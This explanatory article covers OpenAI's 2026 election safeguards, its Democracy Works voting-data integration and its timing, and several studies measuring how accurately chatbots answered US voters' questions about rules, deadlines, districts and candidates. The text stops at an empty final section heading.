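# OpenAI's election safeguards for the 2026 US midterms and other 2026 elections

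## The plan and the elections it was written for

OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, published a plan on 27 May 2026 for how its products would handle that year's elections. The plan was addressed to voters everywhere, but only Brazil and the United States got measures of their own. Brazil held a general election in October, and the US midterms on 3 November decided the whole House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate and many state offices. Axios reported the plan first, in *OpenAI readies cyber, misinformation defenses ahead of elections* (2026), and OpenAI released its own text, *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), the same day.

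OpenAI stated five aims:

- It wants to give people reliable information about voting and results, using vote counts from the Associated Press (AP) and voting rules from Democracy Works, a US nonprofit that compiles them with state and local officials.
- It wants to help the people who defend election systems against hackers, mainly by offering security tools to companies that make voting machines.
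- It wants to make AI-generated images easier to recognise, through an invisible watermark and signed data attached to the file.
- It wants to stop misuse of its tools, such as mass-produced campaign messages and attempts to keep people from voting.
- It wants to watch its models for political bias, so that ChatGPT's answers stay neutral.

The company also endorsed two bills in the US Senate. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act (S. 1213) would prohibit people from knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated content about candidates for federal office. The Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act (S. 2346) would require the Election Assistance Commission, a federal agency, to write voluntary guidelines on AI for election offices.

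Much of this was already public. The trade publication CyberScoop, in *OpenAI heralds cybersecurity, election interference safeguard plans for 2026 midterms*, named the AP agreement as one new element and said other parts came from earlier announcements. OpenAI had announced the watermark the week before. Its security programmes for software developers and verified cyber defenders already existed, and its test for political bias dated from the previous autumn. Axios also counted the Democracy Works partnership as new. Both partnerships were still plans in May. OpenAI said the vote counts would begin in the autumn, and it described the work with Democracy Works in the future tense.

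David Becker, who directs the Center for Election Innovation & Research, welcomed the announcement. He told CyberScoop that it is "always a good thing" when platforms accept an obligation to give users accurate information, and that he hoped others would do the same. He was commenting on OpenAI's intentions, because ChatGPT did not yet have the data and nobody could check how it would perform with it.

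On 20 October OpenAI added a second text to the same web page, above the first. The two are easy to run together, and a careless reader can misdate a measure by five months. The rule that ChatGPT draws certain election images as cartoons, for instance, appears only in the October update and not in the May plan. The order of events was:

- 27 May: OpenAI publishes the May plan.
- 4 October: Brazil votes in the first round.
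- 20 October: OpenAI publishes the October update.
- 25 October: Brazil holds its runoffs.
- 3 November: the United States votes in the midterms.

Brazil's constitution sets the two rounds of voting for the first and last Sundays of October, so the October update fell between them. Many Americans had also voted by then. Midterm voting was already under way on 5 October, when NPR published *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026).

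### Who runs American elections

No national body runs elections in the United States. Each state makes its own rules on how people register, who may vote by mail and what identification voters must show, within limits set by the Constitution and federal law. Counties do most of the work, though cities and towns do it in New England and parts of the Midwest. Federal agencies have narrow roles. The Election Assistance Commission registers makers of voting systems and issues voluntary guidance to election offices, while the Federal Election Commission enforces campaign finance law. Brazil, by contrast, has a single Superior Electoral Court that runs elections nationwide and makes binding rules for them.

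Many ordinary questions that people ask a chatbot therefore have no national answer. The answer to "Can I still register?" depends on where the person lives, the date, and sometimes whether they want to register online, by post or in person. North Dakota does not register voters, some states register people at the polling place on election day, and others close the rolls up to 30 days earlier. Questions about polling places are harder still to answer, because the locations vary by neighbourhood and officials can change them late.

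Results have the same problem, because no federal office publishes a national count on election night. Local offices report their own totals, news organisations add them up, and the outcome becomes official only when local and state officials certify it days or weeks later.

### Where a chatbot's answer comes from

A chatbot can draw a fact from its training data, a web search, or a partner's data feed. The source makes a large difference for a question like the one about registration.

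ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to predict which words are likely to come next. The model stores what it learns in numerical settings rather than in a table it can search, and its training stops at some date. If a user asks for a registration deadline and the model has nothing else to go on, it may give the right date, the date from the last election, or a plausible but invented date (a "hallucination"). The answer is equally fluent in each case. Training data was an especially weak source for the 2026 midterms because the candidates and some of the district boundaries were newer than much of the text.

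Web search gets around the cut-off. The system turns the user's question into a search query, retrieves some pages and gives passages from them to the model, which uses them to write a reply and usually adds links. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The answer can be current, but it can only be as good as the pages retrieved. Katie Harbath pointed out in *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, published in her newsletter Anchor Change, that several large news organisations have blocked AI companies from collecting their articles. That leaves more room for whoever publishes material that chatbots can easily find. According to Democracy Works' *AI and Our Elections Trust Problem* (2026), when a local election office posts no clear, machine-readable information, the search finds something else, which someone may have planted. Even with good pages, a model can take a deadline from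 the wrong year or county.

A data feed removes most of the searching. A partner keeps a structured database, with a field for each deadline or polling place, and updates it as officials make changes. The chatbot's software sends the voter's location to that database and gets back a record, which it either displays unchanged or gives to the model to put into words. Answers can still be wrong if the record is out of date, the software fails to recognise that a question calls for the feed, or the model garbles the record when rewriting it. Democracy Works supplies such feeds and so has an interest in praising them, and Harbath discloses that she sits on its board. Even so, the case for using a maintained record to answer questions about deadlines seems strong.

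Anchor Change noted that these arrangements deal mainly with procedure, and that information about candidates is harder to cover. OpenAI named no comparable partner for candidates' positions, so ChatGPT relies on its training and the web for those.

Adam Johnson, a voter in Morgantown, West Virginia, told NPR that he had spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. On immigration, the chatbot gave him several specific positions Senator Shelley Moore Capito had taken. It did not do the same for Rachel Fetty Anderson, because she had less detailed material publicly available. It also did not fill the gap with her party's usual positions, which was careful but left Johnson with a lopsided comparison.

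Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, expects election tools in their current form to favour candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media, according to *Who should I vote for?* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer. He would prefer that the tools draw on a curated, verified database. Some campaigns have responded by publishing more material online in formats that chatbots handle well, such as bullet points. Velez did not conclude that voters should avoid the tools, because few would otherwise spend hours on research. One Californian in the report faced 61 candidates for governor alone.

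### How many people asked

Most Americans did not use a chatbot for information about the 2026 elections. The best figure comes from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 US adults from 12 to 18 October, in which 8% said they were using chatbots this way (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). That is about 20 million of the country's roughly 270 million adults.

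The figure is small next to other uses of the same tools. Pew's researchers Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, found that about half of adults use chatbots, that about four in ten use them to search for information and that 13% use them for news. (NPR gave the search figure as a share of chatbot users, but it is a share of all adults.)

Other polls have produced much higher numbers. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reported 15%, from a Change Research survey. A poll by Harbath and the Rainey Center, a policy group, found that around 1 in 5 voters had used AI tools to learn about politics or make voting decisions, or might do so, according to Campaigns & Elections' *OpenAI Outlines Election Safeguards Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The poll sampled 1,010 likely voters (Anchor Change, 2026). Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026)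 found that 56% of adults never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which implies that 44% do.

| Poll | Dates (2026) | Who answered | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 6–16 March | 1,000 adults | Any use of chatbots to learn about politics | 44% |
| Change Research, in Caucus AI | 5–10 May | 1,892 registered voters | Very or somewhat likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates | 15% |
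| Rainey Center, in Campaigns & Elections | May | 1,010 likely voters | Have used AI for politics or voting decisions, or might | about 20% |
| Rainey Center, in Anchor Change | May | the same voters | Have ever used AI for politics or voting decisions | 9% |
| Pew, in Van Green | 12–18 October | 5,273 adults | Now using chatbots for information on the 2026 elections | 8% |

Most of the spread comes from how the questions were worded. More than half of the Rainey Center's 1 in 5 had never used AI in this way and said only that they might. Without them, the result is 9%, close to Pew's 8%. Change Research also asked about the future, and its 15% includes people who were only "somewhat" likely to follow through. Verasight asked more broadly about politics in general, and its phrasing probably raised the number. It asked people for their reason "when using AI chatbots" to learn about politics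 and offered "I never" do so as one of the answers, which treats using them as the norm.

The polls also surveyed different populations. Registered and likely voters follow politics more closely than adults in general, so more of them probably look things up by any means. Recruitment may also matter. Pew draws its panel at random from the whole adult population and interviews some members by telephone, whereas Change Research recruited respondents through digital advertisements and text messages and surveyed them all online. People who can be reached that way may be more comfortable with chatbots.

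Pew got a lower number than Change Research even though it asked five months later, when voting was under way and chatbot use had been growing. AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with the research organisation NORC, found that daily use rose from 6% of adults in 2024 to 11% in 2026. Pew's lower number suggests that many people who expected in May to consult a chatbot had not done so by mid-October. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* puts current use at 10 to 15% of Americans, citing recent surveys, but Pew's figure and the Rainey Center's figure for actual use are both below that range.

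Pew's 8% covers every chatbot, so ChatGPT's share is smaller by an unknown amount. The interviews ended 16 days before the election, so they missed anyone who first asked a chatbot in the last two weeks, when questions about polling places are most pressing. The figure also leaves out people who saw AI text without looking for it, such as the AI-written summaries that Google often places above its search results. OpenAI's safeguards don't apply to those summaries. In the Change Research poll, 62% of voters expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates, but Caucus AI could not say how often Google shows the summaries for political searches.

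Caucus AI called its 15% potentially decisive, and in a close race almost any group of that size could be. But its own data weaken the point somewhat, because only 9% of voters who had not decided which party to back for Congress expected to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. In Pew's survey, younger adults were more likely to be asking chatbots about the elections (11% of those under 50, compared with 4% of those aged 50 and over).

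AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,036 adults in July and August, found that only 9% were extremely or very confident that information from AI is reliable and factual. But in the Rainey Center poll, 59% of voters who already used AI for political information said they trusted the information they got.

Pew also asked its 427 election users what they had wanted to know, and let them give more than one answer. Fingerlakes1.com, a local news site in New York State, set out the results in *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026):

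- 76% looked for candidates' positions on issues.
- 71% checked something they had heard or read about candidates or election issues.
- 65% looked for information about candidates' lives and careers.
- 40% wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for.
- 40% asked about registration, polling places or voting by mail.

The small sample gives a margin of error of 5.7 percentage points, but the gap between questions about candidates and questions about logistics is far wider. OpenAI had arranged no dedicated source for the most common questions, which were about candidates. The Democracy Works feed covers logistics, which about 3% of all adults, or roughly 9 million people, had asked a chatbot about by mid-October.

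## Voting information from Democracy Works

Democracy Works is a nonpartisan organization that runs three programmes. The TurboVote website helps people register to vote and sends them reminders, including 13.5 million for the 2026 midterms. The Voting Information Project collects polling place locations from election officials. The Elections API is the data feed that companies such as OpenAI use.

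### Where the data come from

The United States has about 10,000 election jurisdictions, which publish their rules in different ways, according to Democracy Works' *Powering the Election Information Infrastructure AI Depends On* (2026). The nonprofit's researchers collect the information from official government sources, put it into one standard format, and check each election's dates, deadlines and rules twice. They also use some outside tools, which Democracy Works' *Elections API* lists as Google's Civic Information API, the legislation tracker LegiScan and Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics. OpenAI therefore simplifies slightly when it describes the data as compiled "with state and local election officials".

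The resulting records give separate registration deadlines for people who register online, by post or in person, and separate dates for requesting and returning a mail ballot. They also cover eligibility, identification rules and early voting. If staff know that an election is coming but have not finished gathering and checking its data, they flag the record as incomplete. The first version of the API omits these records unless a developer asks for them.

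Election offices publish polling place locations at different times and in different formats. Democracy Works advertises that *Where to Vote* will cover the 2026 general election in all 50 states and Washington, DC, but its coverage of primaries and local elections depends on which offices take part and when they publish. Even with national coverage, data may be missing for some addresses. Google, which distributes polling place data from the Voting Information Project through its own service, warns developers about such gaps.

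Local elections in small places are another gap. Democracy Works (2026) described coverage of elections at every level "for jurisdictions over 5,000 people" in its announcement of the OpenAI partnership. A resident of a smaller village should still get the statewide rules for the midterms but may find nothing about a separate village election.

Stoll, in *AI Giants Turn To George Soros-Funded Nonprofit For Election Information*, an article for the conservative outlet The Daily Wire, criticized the choice of Democracy Works because it had received money from Soros's Open Society and from Pierre Omidyar, another liberal billionaire, and had supported expanded mail-in voting. The article's only example of slant in the voter information was TurboVote's description of a senator's job, which mentions impeachment trials, a duty the Constitution gives the Senate. Stoll reported no errors in deadlines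 or polling places, the facts OpenAI uses the nonprofit for. A funder's politics could more plausibly affect how a guide explains mail voting than which dates it lists.

### One voter's question, step by step

When a voter asks ChatGPT "Where do I vote?", the software first has to recognise that the question calls for the Democracy Works data. OpenAI said in the May plan that the information would appear "when people ask about those topics", but it has not documented how ChatGPT decides. "Where do I vote?" is easy to recognise, but the software might miss a question like "The church hall is closed this year, so where do I go on Tuesday?", which asks for the same information without mentioning voting.

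ChatGPT needs to know where the voter lives. Clarksburg, West Virginia, is in Harrison County, and Kris Warner, the state's secretary of state, pointed out in ABC News' *Should you ask AI about voting?* (2026) that seven other states also have a Harrison County. A voter who names the county but not the state could get the wrong information. Democracy Works' *Integrating Election Data into Generative AI Tools* advises developers to ask for at least the state in response to almost any election question. The state is enough to find a registration deadline, but finding a polling place usually takes a street address. OpenAI has not documented whether ChatGPT asks for an address or estimates the location in some other way, or whether it passes the full address to Democracy Works.

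According to Democracy Works, its software converts an address into map coordinates, works out which election applies there and returns the voting locations with their hours. These can include early voting sites, ballot drop boxes and election-day polling places. In the API's first version, each place has a code that lists areas from largest to smallest, such as "country:us/state:il/place:chicago" for Chicago. A county's code includes its state, so the software can distinguish the eight Harrison Counties once it has the right address.

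Democracy Works promises quick updates when an emergency on election day changes a polling place's location or extends its hours. It also warns developers not to store its replies for long, because they go out of date. OpenAI has not documented how long ChatGPT keeps a reply from Democracy Works before requesting a new one. If officials moved the Clarksburg polling place on the morning of 3 November, an answer based on a reply stored the night before would give the voter the wrong location.

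OpenAI said in the October update that the integration brings the information "directly into ChatGPT", so the voter should get the location in the chat. Some other companies use the data only to send people to a site such as TurboVote. OpenAI has not documented whether the voter sees the original record or a sentence that the model has written from it. Democracy Works tells developers not to let AI paraphrase or summarise its data.

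That advice is hard to follow in languages other than English and Spanish. OpenAI said the integration works "across languages", but Democracy Works describes guidance written only in those two. If a voter asks in Vietnamese, the model will probably have to translate the instructions. Translating an explanation of who may return another person's mail ballot leaves more room for mistakes than translating a street address.

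OpenAI also said that responses link to official election sources, but did not list them. The API provides several such links, such as pages for checking a registration, tracking a ballot or finding the local election office, although not every state has all of them. It also returns a link to a Democracy Works page that shows the source of the data and lets people report errors. OpenAI has not said whether ChatGPT includes this link.

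The links are useful for voters who want to check an answer, but most probably won't, so voters will not catch many errors this way. Democracy Works itself cites research showing that people rarely click source links after reading an AI summary in search results, and uses it to argue that the chat should give the right answer in the first place.

Voters may ask about things the Democracy Works data doesn't cover, such as parking or the length of the queue. ChatGPT then has to search the web or rely on its training. OpenAI has not documented whether ChatGPT shows users which facts come from Democracy Works and which sentences the model wrote from web pages. If both appear in one paragraph, voters have little reason to trust one less than the other.

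### Asking for a whole ballot

A harder request is "Show me everything on my ballot." Adam Johnson, the Morgantown voter who spoke to NPR, began in September by asking ChatGPT to list all the races on his ballot. Ballots depend on the voter's address and can differ between opposite sides of a street, because each home lies in several overlapping districts. These can include districts for Congress, both chambers of the state legislature, the county commission and the school board.

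Democracy Works' API includes contests, candidates and ballot measures, and TurboVote shows users a sample ballot for where they live, according to the organization's *Deliver Accurate Election Data at Scale*. VoteMate, an AI assistant from another nonprofit, uses the data to answer questions about a voter's actual ballot. A team at Stanford Impact Labs plans to compare VoteMate with leading general-purpose models.

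OpenAI has not said that ChatGPT tells users what is on their ballot. In May it promised information on "voting and registration processes", including locations and other logistics. In October it listed registration, deadlines, voting locations and "other election requirements". Neither description mentions candidates or contests. Democracy Works' announcement of the partnership mentions "ballot information", but as part of its whole data set, and a partner can use just part of that. The integration probably covers how to vote but not who is on the ballot.

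If so, ChatGPT has to assemble the Clarksburg voter's ballot from the web. It must identify every district that contains the address, then find the candidates for each office and any local ballot measures. It can fail even on a single prominent race. When the States United Democracy Center, a nonprofit that supports state election officials, asked chatbots who was running for governor in a few states, ChatGPT's list was incomplete almost 90% of the time (*What Voters Deserve From AI*, 2026).

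Luis Lozada, the chief executive of Democracy Works, blamed that result on how models get their information, since they may miss a candidate who filed three days earlier. That problem should shrink by the autumn, when the lists of candidates are final. But matching an address to its districts remains difficult, and voters would struggle to notice a missing race, such as the one for school board, because the list would still look complete. Linking to the official sample ballot is safer, and Democracy Works includes these links in its data.

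### When the integration started

On 20 October, two weeks before election day, OpenAI first said publicly that the integration was working. It described the integration as "now live" but has not published a start date. In May, Democracy Works had promised the service for the autumn. On 30 September, States United wrote in its introduction to an interview with Lozada that the API "will supply" data to the largest AI platforms. This suggests that ChatGPT did not have the data yet, but it is weak evidence because the sentence covered several companies and States United may have written it before 30 September.

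OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* omit the voting integration from the entries for 22 September to 30 October, though they include changes as minor as a new way to pay in Vietnam. The entry for 20 October is about hiding chats behind a PIN. In WPXI's *Election 2026* (2026), Josh Lawson, OpenAI's head of civic and strategic risk, spoke of the partnership as already launched, but that was on election day. The integration probably started between 30 September and 20 October.

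Much of the country had closed registration by the end of that period. State laws set these deadlines for the midterms:

| State | Rule | Last day to register | Position on 20 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 30 days before the election, moved from a Sunday to Monday | 5 October | closed for 15 days |
| Florida | 29 days before | 5 October | closed for 15 days |
| Pennsylvania | 15 days before | 19 October | closed the previous day |
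| Minnesota | in person on election day | 3 November | still possible |

People in the first three states who had not registered by these dates could not vote in the midterms, with narrow exceptions, mainly for military and overseas voters. If the integration started on 30 September, unregistered Texans and Floridians had less than a week to use it before registration closed. If it started on 20 October, registration had already closed in all three states, in Pennsylvania only the day before.

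Roughly 9 million adults had already asked a chatbot about voting logistics when Pew finished interviewing on 18 October, before OpenAI announced that the data were available. Some of them used other chatbots, and some may have reached the integration before the announcement. But a large share of the answers people got from ChatGPT probably came from web search.

TikTok opened an election centre with Democracy Works in January 2024, ten months before that year's vote, so the data supplier does not seem to have been the obstacle. Connecting a chatbot is harder than building a page of voting information because the software has to interpret free-form questions, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, OpenAI announced the partnership more than four months before the Texas and Florida deadlines.

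The late start mattered less for questions about where to vote, because people tend to ask them in the final days, when more of the locations are settled. Some voters could also still apply for mail ballots, since Texas accepted applications until 23 October and Pennsylvania until 27 October. But an unregistered Texan who asked ChatGPT on 21 October could at best learn that the registration deadline had passed.

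## How accurately chatbots answered voters' questions

For most of 2026, ChatGPT had only web search and its training to draw on when voters asked it something. Five organisations tested how well it and other chatbots managed, and their headline failure rates run from 0% to 90%. The tests were:

- Forum AI, a startup that evaluates chatbots, published its results on 20 May. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes 3,136 questions put to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. They covered the news in general, and only some were about elections.
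- States United tested ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries twice, in the autumn of 2025 and in January and February 2026. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) covers both rounds, which asked basic questions about registering, voting and (in 2026) candidates.
- The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies disinformation and extremism, tested six models in June, and ISD published the results on 3 September. For this test de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, collected 2,400 answers about ten states, half in English and half in Spanish.
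- Dewey Square Group, a public affairs firm, tested answers about voting logistics for a group called Innovating for the Public Good. NPR reported the results in October.
- The Washington Post asked six chatbots for voter guides to addresses across the country. Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, analysed more than 3,000 of them in late October.

### Four ways an answer can fail

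Much of the spread comes from what each tester counted as a failure. An answer to a voter can have any of these faults, and sometimes several at once:

- It can be wrong. Meta's model Muse Spark twice told ISD's researchers that election day was 4 November, when it was 3 November.
- It can be outdated, meaning that it was right once. Muse Spark also gave 4 August as the date of Arizona's primary, which the state had moved to 21 July early in the year.
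- It can be incomplete. ChatGPT often named some of the candidates for governor of Arizona and left out others.
- It can be badly sourced, meaning that it rests on a page the voter has little reason to trust, even if the facts happen to be right.

The table shows which faults each headline rate includes.

| Test | Period | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum AI, election questions | published May 2026 | factual error, political lean or poor source | 90% overall |
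| Forum AI, election questions | published May 2026 | factual error | 36% overall |
| Forum AI, all topics | published May 2026 | factual error | 30% overall, 9% for ChatGPT |
| States United, first round | September–October 2025 | factual error | 8.2% for ChatGPT |
| States United, second round | January–February 2026 | factual error | 0% for ChatGPT |
| States United, candidates for governor | January–February 2026 | incomplete list | 88.9% for ChatGPT |
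| de la Fuente and colleagues, English | June 2026 | wrong, outdated or incomplete | 29% overall, 10.7% for ChatGPT's model |
| Dewey Square Group, logistics | reported October 2026 | wrong or outdated | 13.9% overall, about 10% for ChatGPT |
| Schaul and Duncan, guides that named a district | published October 2026 | wrong congressional district | 22% overall |

The 90% figure is the easiest of these to misread, because an answer could fail Forum AI's test even if all its facts were correct. Forum AI called an answer flawed if it had a factual error, a clear partisan lean or a citation to a foreign state-controlled media outlet. Anchor Change, whose author is one of Forum AI's experts, reported the figure under a headline that described the tools as "wrong 90% of the time".

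Counting factual errors alone, four chatbots had an average error rate of nearly 36% on election questions, according to *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by The Star. Grok's rate of nearly 52% raised the average. Forum AI put ChatGPT's rate at about 9% across all topics, by far the lowest of the four. ChatGPT's rate on elections was probably somewhat higher, because the four chatbots together did worse on elections than on the news in general.

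Even the 36% figure is weak evidence of whether a chatbot can give a voter the right deadline, because Forum AI's list of voting-relevant topics included Iran, the economy and public opinion alongside election procedures. Many of its questions concerned current events, and The Star noted that chatbots struggle especially with breaking stories because little about them is online yet.

Forum AI also used AI judges to grade the answers, adjusting them until they agreed with its experts 86% of the time. That seems accurate enough to distinguish ChatGPT's 9% error rate from Grok's 43% rate over all topics, but the 9% itself is less certain. If the judges wrongly flagged one in 20 correct answers, those false alarms would make up about half of ChatGPT's recorded errors.

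### Questions about how to vote

In October 2025, States United researchers asked ChatGPT how to register to vote in six competitive states and when those states' primary and general elections were. They checked each factual claim against official state websites and found errors in 23 of 281 answers (8.2%), but found no errors in early 2026.

The second round, however, covered three states instead of six and asked about more subjects, including mail ballots and polling places. Its published percentages imply that ChatGPT gave about 160 answers, and a chatbot with a true error rate of 2% could plausibly give that many without a mistake. States United cautions that the result holds only for a defined set of questions, in three states, over a few weeks. Some improvement seems likely, but its size is uncertain.

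ISD asked harder questions. Eight of its 15 ordinary questions per state were about that state's own laws and procedures, and it chose the states partly because their rules had recently changed or were being challenged in court. The researchers first used official sources to write a full answer to each question. An AI model then flagged possible problems in the chatbots' answers, and seven analysts made the final judgments.

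OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best of the six models. De la Fuente and colleagues judged 134 of its 150 English answers (89.3%) accurate and complete. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash followed with 84%, and the other four scored between 61% and 66%. The researchers asked each model each question only once, so GPT-5.5's lead over Gemini could be due to chance, but its lead over the other four is too large for that.

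Across all six models, 29% of English answers fell short. More than half of these were incomplete. Their main point was right, but a voter who relied on them could still miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected. States United would have scored most of these incomplete answers as accurate. Another 12% of all answers were outdated or wrong. States United had found no such answers, and ISD probably found so many because its questions were harder.

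The Forum AI, ISD and Dewey Square tests all found rates of flawed answers near 10% for ChatGPT. The similarity is partly a coincidence because the tests measured different things, so 10% is not an established error rate. Forum AI's figure covers all kinds of news. ISD's includes incomplete answers, so the share of GPT-5.5's answers that were wrong or outdated is probably well below 10%. Dewey Square's "about one in ten" counts only wrong and outdated answers about logistics, and is ChatGPT's worst result on that kind of question in 2026.

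#### What an error costs the voter

In Arizona, voters whose signature on a mail ballot does not match the one on file get a few days to confirm that it is theirs. ISD found that every model except Gemini gave the old deadline of five business days after the election, which would have been Tuesday 10 November. The 2026 deadline was five calendar days after the election, Sunday 8 November. If a voter had trusted the chatbot and waited until Monday, their vote would not have counted.

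All six models said in at least one language that Pennsylvania officials could reject a mail ballot just because the voter had left the date off the envelope or got it wrong. A federal appeals court had ended that practice in 2025. The answer is as outdated as the Arizona one, but a voter who followed it would only take care to date the envelope. Someone who had already mailed an undated ballot might worry needlessly or contact the election office.

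Chatbots also explained a rule more reliably when asked about it directly, which favors voters who already know to ask. Utah asks mail voters for a four-digit identification number, but in 2026 officials could still count a ballot without it by checking the signature. When ISD asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. When it asked three broader questions about voting by mail, only 9 of 36 answers mentioned the number, and 4 of those 9 explained the alternative.

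#### Spanish and misleading questions

Every model did worse in Spanish than in English. GPT-5.5's share of good answers fell from 89.3% to 82%, or 11 fewer out of 150, while the average for all six models fell from 71% to 55%. About two-thirds of the overall decline came from incomplete answers, even though the Spanish answers were as long as the English ones or longer. Literal translation caused some of the problems by blurring distinctions such as the one between a polling place and a county election office.

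Even on one of the simplest questions, whether people could vote by mail in a given state, only 42% of answers were accurate and complete when the researchers asked in Spanish, compared with 77% in English.

ISD also asked the models leading questions based on false or misleading claims about subjects such as voting machines and noncitizen voters. The models refuted the claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones. GPT-5.5 gave ambiguous answers in no more than 4% of cases and pointed users to reliable sources more than 90% of the time.

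These were mostly well-known claims that journalists had already checked, and de la Fuente and colleagues warn that models may do worse on new or very local ones. Five of the six models, including GPT-5.5, failed to refute the claim in a question about people collecting other voters' mail ballots in North Carolina. Some hedging may be fair on that question, since the state threw out the result of a 2018 congressional race over illegally handled mail ballots.

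### Questions about who is on the ballot

ChatGPT was much weaker on candidates. Besides giving incomplete lists for governor, it left out candidates in 35.7% of answers about attorney general and 28.6% of answers about secretary of state, States United found. The samples were small (88.9% could be 8 answers out of 9, or 16 out of 18), and Arizona accounted for much of the problem. At least nine people had declared for governor there, and others could still file.

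The lists of candidates were final by the autumn, so the Post's test is a better guide to the answers voters got when most of them were deciding.

The Post's reporters asked six chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Google AI Mode, Perplexity, Microsoft's Copilot and Amazon's Alexa+) to list every race and candidate for a given address, using addresses in every US county. One clear check was whether the chatbot named the right congressional district, since every House seat was up for election.

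Schaul and Duncan reported that 48% of the guides named no district, and that 22% of those that did name one got it wrong. The two percentages have different bases, so adding them together makes no sense. Out of 100 guides:

- 48 named no district.
- 11 named the wrong district (22% of the remaining 52).
- 41 named the right one.

59% of the guides failed to give the correct district, but only 11% gave a wrong one. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) appeared the day before the election with a summary saying that chatbots got basic information wrong "at rates as high as 48 percent". That figure counts every missing district as a wrong one.

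The 11% is also an average over counties rather than voters, so a county with a few hundred residents counts as much as Los Angeles County, whose ten million people live in many districts. Addresses are easier to place in most small counties because the whole county lies inside a single district. The average error rate across voters may therefore have been higher.

#### Why ChatGPT's low error rate is misleading

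Claude and Alexa+ named the wrong district for more than one in five addresses. ChatGPT, Google AI Mode and Perplexity had the lowest error rates, but according to the Post, only because they usually gave no district at all.

Suppose a chatbot names a district for 30 out of 100 addresses and gets 6 of them wrong. Its error rate is 6% across all the addresses, much lower than Claude's, but 20% across the districts it named. A voter who received a district from it would have no more reason to trust it than the Post's average. The Post did not publish ChatGPT's error rate among the guides that named a district, so we cannot tell from its low ranking for errors whether ChatGPT is good at matching addresses to districts.

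Leaving out the district is still better than inventing one, especially if the chatbot tells the voter where to look it up. States United asked ChatGPT for the closest polling place in a state without giving an address, and called a referral the only responsible reply. ChatGPT mentioned the state's election site in 88.2% of its answers to that question, compared with 39.4% of its answers across all of States United's questions.

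The voter guides were less clear-cut. The reporters had supplied an address and asked for a full list, so a guide without a House district omitted part of what they had asked for. Most chatbots told users to check official sources, but they often put this advice after hundreds of words of what looked like a finished guide.

ChatGPT also made mistakes unrelated to districts. It listed a US Senate race for an address in Missouri, although neither of the state's seats was up in 2026. Jevin West, a co-founder of the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, told the Post that chatbots can struggle where information changes rapidly, but that voting is "not something that's changing that quickly". That is true of the Senate, whose terms run for six years, but less true of candidates, district boundaries and deadlines like Arizona's, some of which had changed within the previous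 year or two.

### How one error reached ChatGPT

The Post traced one of ChatGPT's mistakes to a website called myvotega.com, which ChatGPT cited when asked for a guide to an address in Burke County, Georgia. The site had placed the county in the wrong congressional district, and ChatGPT repeated the error. Much of the site's content was labeled as AI-generated.

Kevin Cronin, who runs the site, was surprised that ChatGPT had used it. He described it to the Post as a small test site and said, "I'm just a guy with a laptop." He has since corrected the district, which helps voters in Burke County but doesn't fix whatever led ChatGPT to choose his page over an official one.

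Burke County was not an isolated case, as another frequent source in the Post's test was theballotbrief.com, a site produced largely by AI tools. Its founder, Ben Torres Ezrick, says it draws on official government sources and that accuracy is very important to him. Most of its pages may well be accurate, but a chatbot that relies on such a site is repeating another program's summary of the official record, including any mistakes in it.

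The evidence on ChatGPT's sources is mixed. States United counted an average of 5.6 Wikipedia links in each of its answers about candidates for governor, and almost none of the candidate answers linked directly to a state election site. In ISD's test, government pages made up 95% of GPT-5.5's citations on ordinary questions. The most likely reason for the difference is that the tests covered different subjects. ISD asked about rules, which states publish on their own websites, while information about local candidates and districts is often easier to find on Wikipedia or a small voter-guide site. ISD also used a later model and reached it through OpenAI's developer interface instead of the ChatGPT app.

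Citing good sources did not guarantee accurate answers, either. Gemini came close to GPT-5.5 in accuracy even though government pages made up only 38% of its citations. But answers with no citations were much worse. Only about a third were complete, and fewer than one in ten were in Spanish-language tests. The model had probably skipped the web search and relied on what it had learned in training. For questions about rules, whether a chatbot searches at all may matter more than the mix of pages it finds.

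### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI did not comment on Forum AI's findings for the Bloomberg report that The Star reprinted. But a spokesperson told the Post the company fixes problems when it learns of them, and pointed to the partnership with Democracy Works. The spokesperson added that ChatGPT's search draws on a range of sources and "clearly shows those sources", so people can judge for themselves how reliable the information is.

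The last point is weak in a case like Burke County, where ChatGPT showed its source but the mistake came from that source. To catch it, a voter would have had to open the link, notice the AI label, doubt the district and find an official map, which they could have used in the first place.

Fixing reported problems works up to a point. Schaul and Duncan noticed that ChatGPT seemed to respond differently to requests for voter guides after they contacted OpenAI. But someone has to find the errors first. A national newspaper can check thousands of addresses shortly before a general election, while nobody is likely to do the same for a spring school board race.

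The Post also found that ChatGPT and Claude follow many election answers with a separate link to verified information on a partner's website. States United had recommended something similar, because a fixed link keeps working even when the text above it is wrong. West called the links a step in the right direction but doubted that many people would check official sources.

### Whether the Democracy Works data helped

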